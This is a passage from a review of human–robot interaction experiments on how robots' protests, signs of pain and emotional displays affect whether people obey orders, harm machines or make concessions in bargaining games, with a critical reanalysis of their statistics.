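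Interviewed for Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No* (2016), Briggs acknowledged that some people may have concluded from the repeated protests that the robot had been programmed to reject the order. They would then have had no reason to keep trying, because the instruction sheet did not mention that the fourth order would work. If so, some of the people who seemed to take pity on the robot had instead given up on getting it to obey.

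Briggs suggested that some of the students who never gave in may have treated the robot as a subordinate whose duty was to obey, whatever it felt about the job. If so, people who credit a robot with more of a mind could be harder on it.

If a control group's robot refused three times in a flat voice, without giving a reason or sobbing, the share of people who gave up would show how much of the effect is due to the obstacle alone. A second control group, whose robot gave its reasons calmly, was also missing from the Duisburg experiment. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz ran a follow-up, *When Robots Object*, in which 8 of 21 people gave in to a spoken protest and 11 of 21 to a written one. They acknowledged that they had neither control group and thought the crying probably had little influence, but said that someone should test this.

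### Feeling uncomfortable and bargaining

The effect on people's feelings was much clearer than the effect on their actions. After the first experiment, students rated how comfortable they had felt ordering the robot to knock down the red tower, from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 9 (very comfortable). The average was 8.5 in the control condition and 5.0 in the protest condition, with p = .0001. The published test statistic, F(1, 18) = 23.71, gives a partial eta squared of

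23.71 ÷ (23.71 + 18) = 0.57,

which is four times the usual benchmark for a large effect. With ten people in each group, the exact size is uncertain, but chance is a poor explanation for a gap of 3.5 points. An average of 5.0 is the middle of the scale, however, so the typical student in the protest condition was uneasy at most.

One student wrote that the crying had really been uncomfortable. Another said, "This human is marginally more susceptible to robotic emotional manipulation than I had expected."

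People who toppled the red tower and people who spared it reported similar levels of discomfort, which surprised Briggs and Scheutz. They took this as evidence against the idea that people give in because the protest upsets them, though they noted that a single rating may be too crude a measure.

Another reason for caution is that the people who toppled the tower had seen more distress before they filled in the questionnaire. They had to sit through the whole protest, including the sobbing, while many of those who spared the tower may have stopped at the first or second objection. If discomfort does make people give in, the most sensitive people might stop early with mild unease, while less sensitive people carry on until they feel just as bad. The average ratings would then be alike even though discomfort had driven the decisions.

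Students also thought the robot understood more when it protested. They rated its comprehension at 7.9 out of 9, against 4.1 in the control condition, although the same hidden operator interpreted the orders in both. They thought the protesting robot was less cooperative (6.1 against 8.7) and were more confident that it had disobeyed them (6.2 against 2.4).

Some students tried to bargain, although the sheet had listed only four commands. One told the Nao, "I want you to knock down the red tower and then rebuild it," and another offered to help with the rebuilding. Briggs and Scheutz saw the remarks as a sign of people falling back on social habits, which fits the media equation, but allowed that the students may just have been exploring what the robot could understand. Another student tried to trick the robot by rebuilding the fallen yellow tower in front of the red one, so that it would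 knock down both at once.

Bargaining also made the operator's job harder. The script had the robot turn in a full circle and say that it didn't know what the person meant when a command was not on its list. The operator had to decide whether an offer to rebuild the tower was an unknown command or another order to topple it. Briggs and Scheutz did not report how the operator handled these cases. A confused reply might have made the robot seem more like a machine, and a renewed protest might have made it seem to understand the offer and reject it.

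### Protesting for another robot

In the third experiment, the students watched two Naos. One, Nao-7, built the red tower while the other stood beside it, seemed to watch, and celebrated when the tower was done. The experimenter then took the builder away, and the onlooker received the orders. It made the same protest in the third person, beginning with "Look, Nao-7 just built the red tower!" It also pleaded and sobbed, although it had not built the tower.

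Seven of the 14 students left the tower standing, compared with eight of the 13 in the second experiment, where the robot defended its own work. The difference was not statistically significant. Briggs and Scheutz concluded that the protest and distress matter more than who has been wronged. If people had mainly wanted to spare the builder's feelings, they should have been more reluctant when the robot in front of them was the builder. Whose tower it was should make no difference if they wanted to stop the robot in the room from suffering.

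The result fits that explanation, but the groups are too small to establish that the two kinds of protest work equally well. The difference is 12 percentage points in favour of the robot that defended its own tower, with a 95% interval from −26 to 49 points, so defending its own work could make a robot far more persuasive or somewhat less. The explanation based on futility also predicts similar results for both robots, since they refused the same number of times.

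Although the onlooker behaved almost exactly like the builder, students rated it as more autonomous (7.2 against 4.9 on a scale from 1, "remotely controlled", to 9, "autonomous"). The researchers suggested that a robot that speaks up for another seems more socially sophisticated, or that people find it harder to believe that one hidden person is controlling both robots. But students also rated the onlooker's comprehension lower, at 5.9 against 8.3, which doesn't fit well with the first explanation.

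Believing that the robot was autonomous may have made people more likely to give in. In the second experiment, the five students who toppled the tower were more inclined to believe that someone was controlling the robot remotely (7.6 out of 9, against 4.4 among the eight who spared it). Someone was, and a person who suspects this has good reason to see the sobbing as an act. But the students answered this question afterwards, when those who had made the robot cry might have found it consoling to think that a person was controlling it. The third experiment showed no such difference, and the researchers asked many questions about the robot, a few of which would show differences by chance.

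Three students in the third experiment expressed regret. One wrote that they would leave the tower up next time "Because it made the robot cry." Two others expressed no regret and only wanted to change the order in which the towers fell. One of these two would have had the red tower toppled first, to see the robot's mood while it knocked down the others.

### From drink cans to unethical orders

Briggs and Scheutz pointed out that the students had little to gain by toppling the red tower, and doubted that many would have left it standing if they had been paid well to knock down all three. Stricter instructions might also have led more students to topple it, for example if the task had counted as a success only when every tower was down. Briggs and Scheutz did not claim that a sobbing robot would prevent wrongdoing on a battlefield, and they warned that the same displays could steer people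 towards harmful ends.

The experiments also did not test whether protests make people behave more ethically. Knocking down a stack of cans to test a robot is hardly wrong, and the students who gave in were doing less of what the researchers had asked. The experiments measured how easily a robot can put people off a harmless task. A protest might be less likely to stop someone determined to do harm, while someone who had failed to notice a danger might need only a reminder.

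In their 2021 review, Briggs and colleagues described a study in which a robot refused requests without showing distress. Fifty-eight Americans watched videos of a Pepper robot teaching two people the board game Battleship. When one player left the room, the other asked the robot for a hint about how to win or asked it to check the absent player's wallet for money. Pepper responded with a mild question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or with a rebuke that called the request wrong.

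Viewers found the rebuke too harsh for the request for a hint, and there was weaker evidence that they found the question too soft for the request to search the wallet. The robot became clearly less likeable only when it rebuked the player who wanted a hint. The viewers were watching a video and had not given the order themselves, so their ratings cannot show which refusal would have changed the player's mind. People might also like a robot less if it sobs over drink cans. In the second and third tower experiments, people who had toppled the red tower rated the robot as more annoying than those who had spared it (3.4 against 1.6 out of 9), though neither group found it very annoying.

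More recent work separates emotion more carefully from the other parts of a refusal. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), people read about a supervisor who tells a robot to carry a crate that is too heavy for it. The robot complies, refuses by saying that it is worried about the danger, or refuses and offers to fetch a dolly instead. Readers rate how appropriate each response is, how much they would trust the robot, and whom they would blame for an accident. The worried refusal still differs from the practical one in more than emotion, because only the practical one offers another way to move the crate.

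## Robots and virtual people that show pain

The students who ordered Nao to knock down a tower had nobody beside them urging them to continue. In another group of experiments, an experimenter tells the participant to hurt a machine and insists when the participant hesitates. If the machine then shows pain, the participant has to weigh its display of distress against the orders of a person in authority.

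Several of these experiments copy the obedience studies that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in the 1960s. Milgram told participants that they were helping with research on punishment and learning. Each participant was the "teacher" and tested a "learner" on pairs of words. For every wrong answer, the teacher was told to give the learner what seemed to be an electric shock, raising the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor who received no shocks, but he pretended to be in more and more pain and eventually begged to stop. In the best-known version, 65 percent of participants continued to 450 volts. Many of them sweated, trembled, stuttered or laughed nervously.

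Researchers can no longer repeat this experiment in full, because it deceived people into believing they were torturing a stranger. When the learner is a robot or an animated character, participants know they are not hurting a person, and researchers can study what participants do when it seems to suffer.

### A robot that begs for the shocks to stop

Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005), in *Robot Abuse*, put a Lego robot in the learner's place in Milgram's experiment. The robot could show emotions on its face and shake its arms, and it moved more violently as the voltage rose. It spoke in a synthesised voice and followed Milgram's script, with lines such as "Please, please stop" and "My circuits cannot handle the voltage". The experimenter told participants that the robot had a new emotional learning algorithm that was sensitive to electricity. They had to shock it for every mistake,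 adding 15 volts each time, even if it refused to continue. When a participant wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them to go on, up to three times.

All 20 participants, who were students and employees of the university in Eindhoven, went to 450 volts. The robot's plea stopped nobody.

The experiment had no control condition in which the robot took the shocks in silence. This matters less than usual because none of the 20 participants refused. That result is compatible with a true refusal rate of at most about 17 percent, so the plea is unlikely to have raised refusals by more than 17 percentage points. The estimated increase for the frightened Nao in Duisburg was 28 points, although its interval reached down to 13.

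Bartneck and colleagues wrote that the participants showed compassion for the robot, but that the experimenter's urging was always enough to make them continue. They did not say how they measured compassion or how often the experimenter urged participants on. A count of the urgings would have shown how reluctant each person was, which the final voltage could not show because everyone reached the maximum. In a fuller account of the same experiment, *Exploring the abuse of robots*, Bartneck and Hu (2008) acknowledged this ceiling and wondered whether participants would have gone beyond it if they could.

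The paper mainly compares the robot with Milgram's human learner, but sources disagree about which of Milgram's figures to use. Bartneck and colleagues used 40 percent, from the "Proximity" variant on which they modelled their experiment, where the teacher and the learner sat in the same room. *Punishable AI* (Rossmy, Völkel and colleagues, 2020) compares the Eindhoven result with the familiar 65 percent from Milgram's baseline. In the baseline, the teacher heard the learner's recorded protests but the learner was in another room (Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues, 2018, *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*). The 40 percent figure is the closer match because the robot stood on the table in front of the participant.

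The robot result, in which all 20 participants obeyed, differs clearly from both figures. If 26 of 40 people (65 percent) had obeyed with a human learner, Fisher's exact test would still give a p value of about .002 for the difference. But Milgram ran around 30 versions of his study, and obedience ranged from 0 to 100 percent, so a robot experiment can look harsh or mild depending on which version it is compared with. The two groups also lived on different continents some forty years apart, and participants were not randomly assigned to them.

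Bartneck and colleagues concluded that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing humans, and that the media equation therefore has a limit. The result fits that conclusion, but participants may also have doubted that electricity hurts a machine that runs on it. Rossmy and colleagues report that participants in an earlier study questioned whether shocks had any effect on a robot. The cover story also presented the shocks as helping the robot learn.

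### A virtual woman behind a window

In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (2006), Slater, Antley and colleagues at University College London used an animated woman as the learner. The participant sat in a "Cave", a small room whose walls and floor are screens, and wore glasses that made the images look three-dimensional. The woman appeared life-sized behind a window. Participants knew for certain that she was not real, and the researchers wanted to know whether they would still respond to her as if she were.

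Participants read out a word and four possible partners for it, and the woman had to pick the right one. She gave a wrong answer or none on 20 of the 32 trials, and each time the participant had to turn up the voltage and press a button, which made an electric buzz.

Twenty-three participants could see and hear the woman throughout. She showed increasing discomfort and said that she had "never agreed to this". At the eleventh question she shouted "Stop the experiment!", and when the experimenter reminded the participant that failing to answer counted as a wrong answer, she told the participant not to listen to him. Near the end her head slumped forward and she stopped responding. The other 11 participants saw and heard her only during a few seconds of introductions. Then a partition closed, and she sent her answers as text and never protested.

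All 11 people in the text group gave all 20 shocks. In the visible group, 17 of 23 did. Of the six who stopped early, three gave 19 shocks, and the others gave 18, 16 and 9.

The difference in early stopping is 26 percentage points, but the groups are small. Slater and colleagues did not report a test of the difference. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p value of about .15, so chance could account for it. The share of people who stopped also overstates how many shocks the virtual woman was spared, because the visible group still gave 440 of 460 possible shocks, or 96 percent. One person accounts for 11 of the 20 missing shocks, and the three who stopped after 19 shocks refused only once the woman seemed to have lost consciousness.

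After her first direct plea, a shout for the experiment to stop, everyone in the analysis still said "Incorrect" and gave the sixth shock. But the researchers had left three people out of the visible group's results. One knew Milgram's work well and had decided in advance to leave early. Another had overstated his age. The third had stopped after five shocks, and so may have been the one person this plea persuaded. Including that participant would raise the number who stopped early to seven of 24.

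The groups differed more clearly when the experimenter asked participants at the end whether they had ever wanted to stop. Twelve of the 23 in the visible group said yes or had stopped, compared with one of the 11 in the text group, a difference of 43 percentage points with a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 70. Slater and colleagues report p = .0097, and Fisher's exact test gives about .02. Everyone who wanted to stop said this was because of negative feelings about what was happening. Five of the 12 said they knew Milgram's study well, which may have shaped their behaviour, although the researchers found no significant effect of that knowledge.

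Half of those who wanted to stop continued to the end. When they asked the experimenter for advice, he said that continuing was best for the experiment, but that they could stop whenever they wanted.

Sensors on the participants' skin recorded stress as it happened. Skin conductance, which rises when a person is aroused and sweats slightly, was higher in the visible group around the shocks. The two groups began alike and drew apart with the later shocks, when the woman was in more distress. Heart rates followed a similar course:

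| Heart rate (beats per minute) | Resting, before the test | Start of the test | End of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman seen and heard | 70.2 | 74.4 | 78.0 |
| Text only | 77.7 | 82.0 | 78.7 |

Both groups' heart rates rose by about four beats per minute when the test began. The rate then kept rising in the group that could see the woman, while the text group's fell back almost to its resting level. Since both groups pressed the same button and heard the same buzz, Slater and colleagues attribute the difference to the woman's protests.

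The questionnaire on bodily symptoms such as trembling and sweating gives weaker evidence. The visible group's median score rose from 7.6 to 14.8, a statistically significant increase, while the text group's rise from 12.1 to 17.4 was not significant. But the text group was half the size, its score rose nearly as much, and it ended higher. On its own, this measure doesn't show that the woman's protests upset people more.

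People who could see the woman also hesitated when she stared silently at them instead of answering the 28th question. They waited a median of 23 seconds before declaring the answer incorrect, compared with 7 seconds in the text group, and one waited 78 seconds. Eight people in the visible group read the question out again, and nobody in the text group did. One person called "Hello? Hello?" to her and then told the experimenter that she wasn't answering.

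These results do not show that the virtual woman's signs of pain alone caused the reactions. The text group could not see or hear her and received no protests, so the comparison mixes three differences. Slater and colleagues point out that they do not know what would have happened if she had protested by text, or if people had only heard her voice. In a pilot with three participants, she was visible but showed no discomfort, yet one participant claimed to see signs of it and felt uneasy about continuing, so seeing her face may be enough to make some people uneasy.

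Bartneck and Hu later cited this experiment as showing that 17 of 20 participants gave the highest shock, and compared that with 40 percent in Milgram's "Proximity" variant. The correct figure is 17 of 23, or 74 percent, which is closer to the 65 percent in Milgram's baseline. Neither variant exactly matches the London setup, in which the virtual woman was behind a window. The London experimenter put less pressure on participants than Milgram's did, and the virtual woman protested more mildly than Milgram's actor, who shouted, banged and complained of a heart condition. One London participant was not very upset because the virtual woman did not scream at him or insult him.

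### Helping the learner while shocking him

Two people in the London experiment admitted afterwards that they had stressed the correct word while reading out the words, to help the woman. Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues tested whether this was common. They built a new version with a male virtual learner who wore the university's sweatshirt and protested, cried out in pain and finally fainted. Forty male students took part. When a student hesitated, the experimenter said "Please continue", and if he was still reluctant, she asked whether he wanted to quit.

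Six of the 40 quit, which is 15 percent. The rest gave all 20 shocks.

The researchers recorded the students' voices and compared how loudly they read the correct word and the other words in each set. The correct word appeared in capital letters, which might lead anyone to emphasise it, so as a control they asked 20 other men to read the same words in the same virtual room with no learner and no shocks. These men read the correct word about 3.9 decibels louder than the rest, and the students who faced the learner stressed it more.

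That extra emphasis depended on a task the students had done beforehand. Half had listed good things about science and what they had in common with scientists, and the other half had answered the same questions about being a student. The science group stressed the correct word 3.3 decibels more than the controls, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 6.2. The student group stressed it 1.9 decibels more, with an interval of −1.0 to 4.7, which includes zero.

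The experiment partly tested Milgram's explanation for obedience, which was that people under orders enter an "agentic state" and focus so closely on the authority's demands that they stop paying attention to the victim. Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues argue that people who feed a learner the answers are still paying attention to him. They prefer an account called "engaged followership", in which people continue because they identify with the scientific purpose and believe it is right to go on, whatever else they feel. The science group fits this account in some ways. It gave the learner more help than the student group did and probably waited longer before the last two shocks. It also reported a smaller rise in stress (15.8 against 28.7 points on the symptoms questionnaire), which at first sight suggests less concern.

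The researchers suggest that helping relieved the students' stress, because a learner who still answers wrong after a hint seems responsible for his own shock. They proposed this after seeing the results and call it tentative.

The control group read to an empty room, and people may stress the important word whenever they speak to a listener, in pain or not. A group that read to a calm learner would have shown how much of the emphasis came from the learner's suffering. The controls were also about five years older on average, and the researchers recruited them after the main experiment instead of assigning people to groups at random.

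What people experience before a session can also change how willing they are to give shocks. Neyret, Navarro and colleagues (2020), in *An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality*, had 60 men enter a virtual bar. Some took the place of one of a group of men harassing a woman, others also took the woman's place, and a control group saw only the empty bar. In a later Milgram scenario, the men who had been in the woman's place gave fewer shocks.

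### A robot that trembles when people break its legs

Rossmy and colleagues used visible damage instead of electric shocks. Their insect-like robot was a clear plastic plate with exposed circuits and six thin legs. Participants in Munich had to teach it to walk along a path by punishing it whenever it strayed. The punishments got worse in a fixed order. Participants scolded the robot twice, then twice shone a torch at a light sensor where its eyes might have been, and then broke off its legs, one per trial. The robot did not react to scolding, but it trembled when someone shone the torch at it or broke a leg. It could not actually learn, and it strayed at random.

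Video recordings exist for 19 participants, none of whom stopped during the scolding or the dazzling. Three stopped before breaking the first leg, and the other 16 broke it and continued until the robot could no longer walk or the trials ran out.

In interviews, 12 of 20 participants expressed sympathy for the robot. Seven felt uncomfortable about breaking its legs, and seven called the punishment cruel. The trembling affected several of them. One found the dazzling "awful because it wriggled all the time". Another thought the wriggling might mean the robot had feelings. A third said a piece of metal would have been easy to break, but "he kind of made facial expressions", although the robot had no face.

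The trembling did not shorten the punishment. Participants dazzled the robot for an average of 7.7 seconds the first time and 12.5 seconds the second, though the times varied very widely. Some were waiting for the robot or the experimenter to tell them when to stop. A display of distress also seems able to encourage the act it appears to protest against. Ten participants thought that dazzling had improved the robot's walking, compared with six for scolding, so some may have taken the trembling as a sign that the punishment worked. For one participant, the robot's resistance was part of the appeal because it made them feel "a little powerful".

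Some signs of unease had causes other than the robot's apparent pain. Nervous laughter was most common during the first scolding, when 68 percent of participants laughed, compared with 37 percent at the first broken leg. Ten people felt awkward about scolding a robot, and one could not think of anything to say to it. These reactions look more like embarrassment than pity. Eleven participants were reluctant to break the legs because they did not want to destroy the robot, and most probably realised from the screws and circuit boards that someone could repair it.

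The three who stopped at the first leg may not all have refused. The experimenter ended a session after a participant's third hesitation, which could include asking a question or being unsure what to do. The researchers excluded a 21st participant who had asked three questions before the first scolding.

Every participant met a robot that trembled, so it is unknown whether the trembling affected refusals. Breaking the robot's legs always came after scolding and dazzling it, so people may have got used to punishing it by then, a possibility that Rossmy and colleagues raise.

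### Blows to robots that show no pain

People also feel uneasy about hurting robots that give no sign of suffering. In *To kill a mockingbird robot* (2007), Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues asked 25 students to play for three minutes with a Crawling Microbug, a small robot that moves towards light. A laptop then announced that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence. The experimenter gave the student a hammer and told them to kill the robot so that it would not pass its genes on to the next generation. When students hesitated, the experimenter insisted that the killing was absolutely necessary for the study.

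All 25 robots were damaged. Two had only scratches, and six were almost completely destroyed. Yet many of the students seemed to feel bad about it. One said, "I didn't like to kill the poor boy," and another, "This is inhumane!" According to Bartneck and Hu, almost everyone giggled or laughed in the few videos that had sound, much as some of Milgram's participants had.

The experimenters had made some of the robots clumsy by turning down one of their two light sensors. Students hit these "stupid" robots 9.6 times on average, compared with 3.4 times for the "smart" ones (p = .045). This difference is weak evidence that students were gentler with the smart robots, because the experimenter repeated the order until the robot's lights went out, so the number of blows depended on how hard and how accurately each student struck. A student might strike once, hard, to spare the robot suffering, or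 tap it lightly many times to do as little damage as possible. Bartneck and Hu saw both patterns on the videos. They had also planned to time the students' hesitation, but a camera fault lost the sound on about two thirds of the videos.

Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, measured people's hesitation to strike a robot. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 101 people watched a Hexbug Nano, an insect-like toy robot, and were then given a mallet and told to strike it. The toy either moved or lay still. Some participants also read a story about it. One version described a friendly, easily distracted robot called Frank that liked the colour red. The other described an unnamed object that had recently got out of the building and had behaved oddly ever since.

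| Average hesitation | Story | No story |
|---|---|---|
| Toy moved | 5.1 s | 4.4 s |
| Toy lay still | 6.5 s | 2.6 s |

A story clearly made people hesitate longer when the toy lay still (p < .004), but made little difference when it moved. Movement alone had no clear effect, though Darling and colleagues had expected one. They suggest that some people dislike the way insects move, or that the toy's simple scuttling disappointed people who had just read about Frank.

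Across both kinds of toy, the results for the two stories were weaker. One-sided tests gave p values of .045 for Frank and .047 for the other story, but two-sided tests would give about .09 for each. The evidence that stories had an effect therefore comes largely from the toy that lay still.

Participants also completed a questionnaire on *empathic concern*, the tendency to feel compassion for others. Those who scored above the median hesitated for 6.4 seconds, and the others for 3.6. Darling and colleagues take this as evidence that empathy caused some of the delay, because worry about breaking something valuable should not depend on compassion. In the story conditions, one participant reported sympathy for Frank because "I am also here in the Lab for a few month". The toy was cheap, and every participant received one as a gift, so its price probably mattered less than that of the large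 robot in Glasgow.

Darling and colleagues gave anyone who did not strike the toy a hesitation time one second longer than that of the slowest person who did. This suits the statistical tests, which use only the order of the times, but it makes a refusal look almost the same as a long pause. The times therefore do not show how many people refused, and the paper does not give the number.

Only three people in the Glasgow experiment refused to hit Pepper, but many more were distressed. Of the 65 people Riddoch and Cross interviewed, 29 described negative feelings such as sadness, guilt or anxiety, and one was close to tears. Thirty-one were relieved when they learned that they did not have to hit it. Nine compared hitting the robot to hitting someone weaker, such as a child or a puppy. Seven, however, felt nothing, and five were excited about smashing a robot that was supposed to be shatterproof.

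The robot Pepper never showed pain, but some people imagined that it might feel pain or plead. Thirteen worried about how it might react, and one expected it to scream "oh no, don't do it!" Another hoped it would be switched off because they thought it could probably feel pain.

### Do signs of pain change feelings more than actions?

In most of these experiments, many more people felt bad than refused. The table leaves out the toy robot because the number of refusals is missing.

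| Machine | Its distress display | People who carried out the order | Signs of discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lego robot | Begged and shook its arms | 20 of 20 gave every shock | Compassion, not counted |
| Virtual woman, seen and heard | Protested, then slumped | 17 of 23 gave every shock | 12 of 23 had wanted to stop |
| Virtual woman, text only | None | 11 of 11 gave every shock | 1 of 11 had wanted to stop |
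| Virtual man | Protested, then fainted | 34 of 40 gave every shock | Stressed the correct answers |
| Six-legged robot | Trembled | 16 of 19 broke a leg | 12 of 20 expressed sympathy |
| Microbug | None | 25 of 25 damaged the robot | Some objected, not counted |
| Pepper | None | All but 3 agreed to strike | 29 of 65 had negative feelings |

Part of this gap between distress and refusal comes from how researchers measure them. Admitting to a bad feeling is easy, while refusing means letting down an experimenter who is sitting nearby. Slater and colleagues also counted everyone who stopped as having wanted to stop, so the number who stopped could never exceed the number who wanted to. In any distressing task, more people would probably feel bad than refuse, whether or not the victim showed pain.

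Of these experiments, only the one with the virtual woman had a control condition without signs of pain. Her display of pain raised the wish to stop by 43 points and actual stopping by 26. Only the first difference is statistically clear, but the intervals for the two differences overlap widely, and the text group differed from the other group in more than the display. The experiment therefore modestly supports the claim that signs of pain affect people's feelings more reliably than they stop people from following an order.

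There is less evidence about guilt. The experimenters asked about stress, sympathy or the wish to stop, and participants mentioned guilt by name mainly in the interviews about the robot Pepper. They felt guilty about what they had agreed to do, even though Pepper showed no pain.

Refusal is also a crude measure of how a display affects people, because many who obeyed made the act milder or delayed it. In London they waited, repeated the question or stressed the right answer. In Munich, most broke the robot's legs evenly on both sides, which kept it balanced and able to walk for longer. Some of Milgram's participants kept the shocks as short as they could. An experimenter who records only whether people pressed the button would miss this, though a delay of 16 seconds would do little to help a learner who could really suffer.

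How people judge the treatment of robots can also differ from how they treat robots themselves. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, showed people 16 videos of violence against a human or a robot and found no significant difference in how moral the viewers judged the acts to be. People in the laboratory treated humans and robots very differently, at least if Milgram's participants are a fair comparison for those in Eindhoven. However, the viewers were judging someone else's actions, and nobody was urging them to join in.

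That urging may explain why pleas worked better in Duisburg and in the tower experiments than in Eindhoven. The students with the frightened Nao had only been told that they could switch it off if they liked. In the shock experiments, too, fewer people quit when the experimenter pressed harder. Nobody quit in Eindhoven, where the experimenter urged people on up to three times. Fifteen percent quit the experiment with the virtual man, where the experimenter said "Please continue" and then offered a way out. Twenty-six percent quit the one with the virtual woman, where the experimenter reminded people that they could stop whenever they wanted. This could be a coincidence, since there were only three experiments and they also differed in the learner, the country and the year. None of the researchers varied how hard the experimenter pushed while keeping the machine's display the same.

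## Sadness and need in bargaining, persuasion and requests for help

In the shock experiments, a machine showed pain while an experimenter told people to keep hurting it. Showing emotion can also help a machine persuade people to give it a larger share of a sum of money, make a donation or use less energy. Researchers often study this with bargaining games, where the size of an offer is a finer measure than whether someone presses a button.

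A machine's sad face can raise a person's offer for two reasons. The person may feel sorry for the machine, or may take the face as information that the offer is too low and the machine will reject it. Someone who cares only about money would respond to the information and ignore the apparent suffering. If pity drives the effect, a sad face should raise offers more than an angry one, and it should work even when the machine cannot refuse. If information drives it, anger should work at least as well as sadness, and a typed complaint should work as well as a face.

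### A mouth that follows the offer

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any amount above zero, but people often reject offers they find insulting. An analysis of 75 results from such games found that proposers offer 40 percent of the money on average and responders reject 16 percent of offers.

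In *Emotional Expression in Simple Line Drawings of a Robot's Face*, Terada and Takeuchi (2017) had 26 students at Gifu University in Japan play the game once as proposers against a small humanoid robot, whose head was a screen showing a face made of a few lines. Each student had a minute to divide 100 points, worth about ten dollars, by moving a slider. For half the students, the robot's mouth stayed a straight line. For the others, its corners turned down when the slider moved towards a low offer and up when it moved towards a high one. The researchers delayed the movement by one second so it would look less like the work of a simple program.

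| Robot's mouth | Average offer out of 100 | SD |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the offer | 51.6 | 6.9 |
| Stayed straight | 38.7 | 17.4 |

The moving mouth raised offers by about 13 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 24. Students who saw the straight mouth offered about what people usually offer each other.

Terada and Takeuchi cannot tell whether students pitied a sad robot, because either the downturned mouth or the smile could have raised offers. They asked students whether they had perceived emotions in the picture, but not which ones. The mouth was also straight at 50 points, so students may have moved the slider until the face looked neutral. Offers were much closer together in this group, and their average was almost exactly the point at which the frown disappeared, so few students can have offered much more to get a smile. But an even split is also the obvious fair offer, and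 a mouth that responded to their offers may have reminded students to think about fairness. The researchers propose putting the neutral face at a different offer to separate these explanations.

The game's rules also give selfish players a reason to watch the robot's mouth. A proposer who thinks the robot will accept 40 points nine times out of ten can expect 0.9 × 60 = 54 points from that offer, more than the 50 from an even split, which the robot is certain to accept. If a downturned mouth convinces the proposer that the robot will accept only six times out of ten, that falls to 0.6 × 60 = 36 points, and the even split becomes the better choice. The students' instructions stated that the screen would show the responder's response, which invited them to use the face in this way.

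Players may therefore have raised their offers because the sad mouth suggested that a low offer would be rejected, which explains the result at least as well as pity does. A *dictator game*, in which the other player must accept any offer, would remove the fear of rejection. If a sad mouth raised offers there too, that fear could not be the explanation.

Ten of the 13 students who saw the mouth move said afterwards that they had realised a program was making it follow the slider. The group still offered more, although the students may have realised a program was controlling the mouth only after they had decided.

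In a second study, 40 students came in pairs who knew each other and went to separate rooms. Each thought that the face on the screen showed the other's reactions, but the same program controlled it. Offers averaged 51.1 points with the moving face and 40.2 with the still one. This 11-point difference is close to the 13-point difference with the robot, and Terada and Takeuchi conclude that the line-drawn face works as well for a robot as for a person. The groups are too small to establish that, and the researchers ran the two studies separately, with the face on a robot in one and in the corner of a computer screen in the other.

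### Angry, sad and guilty opponents

Anger is a useful comparison because an angry machine doesn't seem to need help. *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents* (de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, 2011) describes an experiment in which 150 people at the University of Southern California negotiated with a computer, knowing it was one. Each played the seller of a batch of mobile phones and bargained over the price, warranty and service contract. A table showed them how many points each outcome was worth, up to 760 for the best possible deal. More points improved their chance of winning $100 in a lottery, and they got none if the negotiation failed.

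The computer made the same six offers to every seller. After the seller's first, third and fifth offers, it showed anger, happiness or no emotion, either through an animated face or in typed sentences. When showing anger, the computer typed, for example, that it was "starting to get really angry", and when showing no emotion, it typed, "Here is my offer". The researchers measured the *concession*, the number of points by which a seller's demand fell between the first and last rounds.

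A year later, *The Effect of Virtual Agents' Emotion Displays and Appraisals* (de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, 2012) added sadness and guilt to the emotions tested. This time the 204 participants, recruited online, only imagined the negotiation. They read that they had opened with a demand worth 655 points, watched a video of a virtual man called David reacting to it, and said what they would demand next.

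| Opponent's display | Average concession in the 2011 negotiation | Average concession in the 2012 imagined negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 48 points | 52 points |
| No emotion | 100 points | 97 points |
| Sadness | Not tested | 77 points |
| Guilt | Not tested | 126 points |
| Anger | 151 points | 138 points |

In both experiments, people gave up nearly three times as much to an angry opponent as to a happy one, a statistically clear difference. The comparison with a neutral opponent is less certain. In the 2011 experiment, the angry opponent gained 51 points more than the neutral one, about 7 percent of the best possible deal, but the 95% interval runs from about −6 to 108. Because the neutral computer made the same offers and also typed or showed a face, those 51 points are a fair estimate of the effect of the emotion itself, which the experiments with pleading robots could not isolate.

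The researchers left out of the 2011 averages 24 sellers who reached a deal before the sixth round, reasoning that they had probably not taken the task seriously. But these sellers may have settled early because of their opponent's mood. The exclusions were also uneven, removing at least eight people who faced a smiling computer and at most four who faced a scowling one.

The experiment found no sign that looking sad won David concessions through pity. People conceded 20 points less to him when he looked sad than when he showed no emotion, with a 95% interval from about 72 points less to 32 points more. They recognised the sadness, rating it 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. They also said they would be more likely to walk away from a sad David than from a happy one, and less likely to accept his counteroffer.

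In earlier studies of bargaining between people, participants conceded more to a sad opponent, apparently to relieve the other's pain, and less to a guilty one, who seemed to be making amends for something. David's guilt appeared instead to win more than a neutral face did, although that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people took his guilt as a cry for help because he was only reacting to a first offer and had done nothing to feel guilty about.

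This is the only result in the two experiments that looks like a response to need, and the ratings of David's face complicate it. People who saw the guilty David rated his sadness (4.5) higher than his guilt (3.8). If they were responding to need, the sad David should have received at least as much, but he received about 50 points less. Chance may account for much of this pattern, because about 41 people saw each face and their answers varied widely.

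De Melo and colleagues prefer an explanation they call *reverse appraisal*. An emotion reflects how someone judges an event, including whether it helps their goals and who is to blame for it. An observer can work backwards from the expression to the judgement, and then guess what the person will do next. People thought the offer served David's goals better when he smiled (5.7 out of 7) than when he looked angry (2.9) or sad (2.8). Once the researchers controlled for these beliefs, how joyful, sad or angry David seemed no longer predicted how much people conceded.

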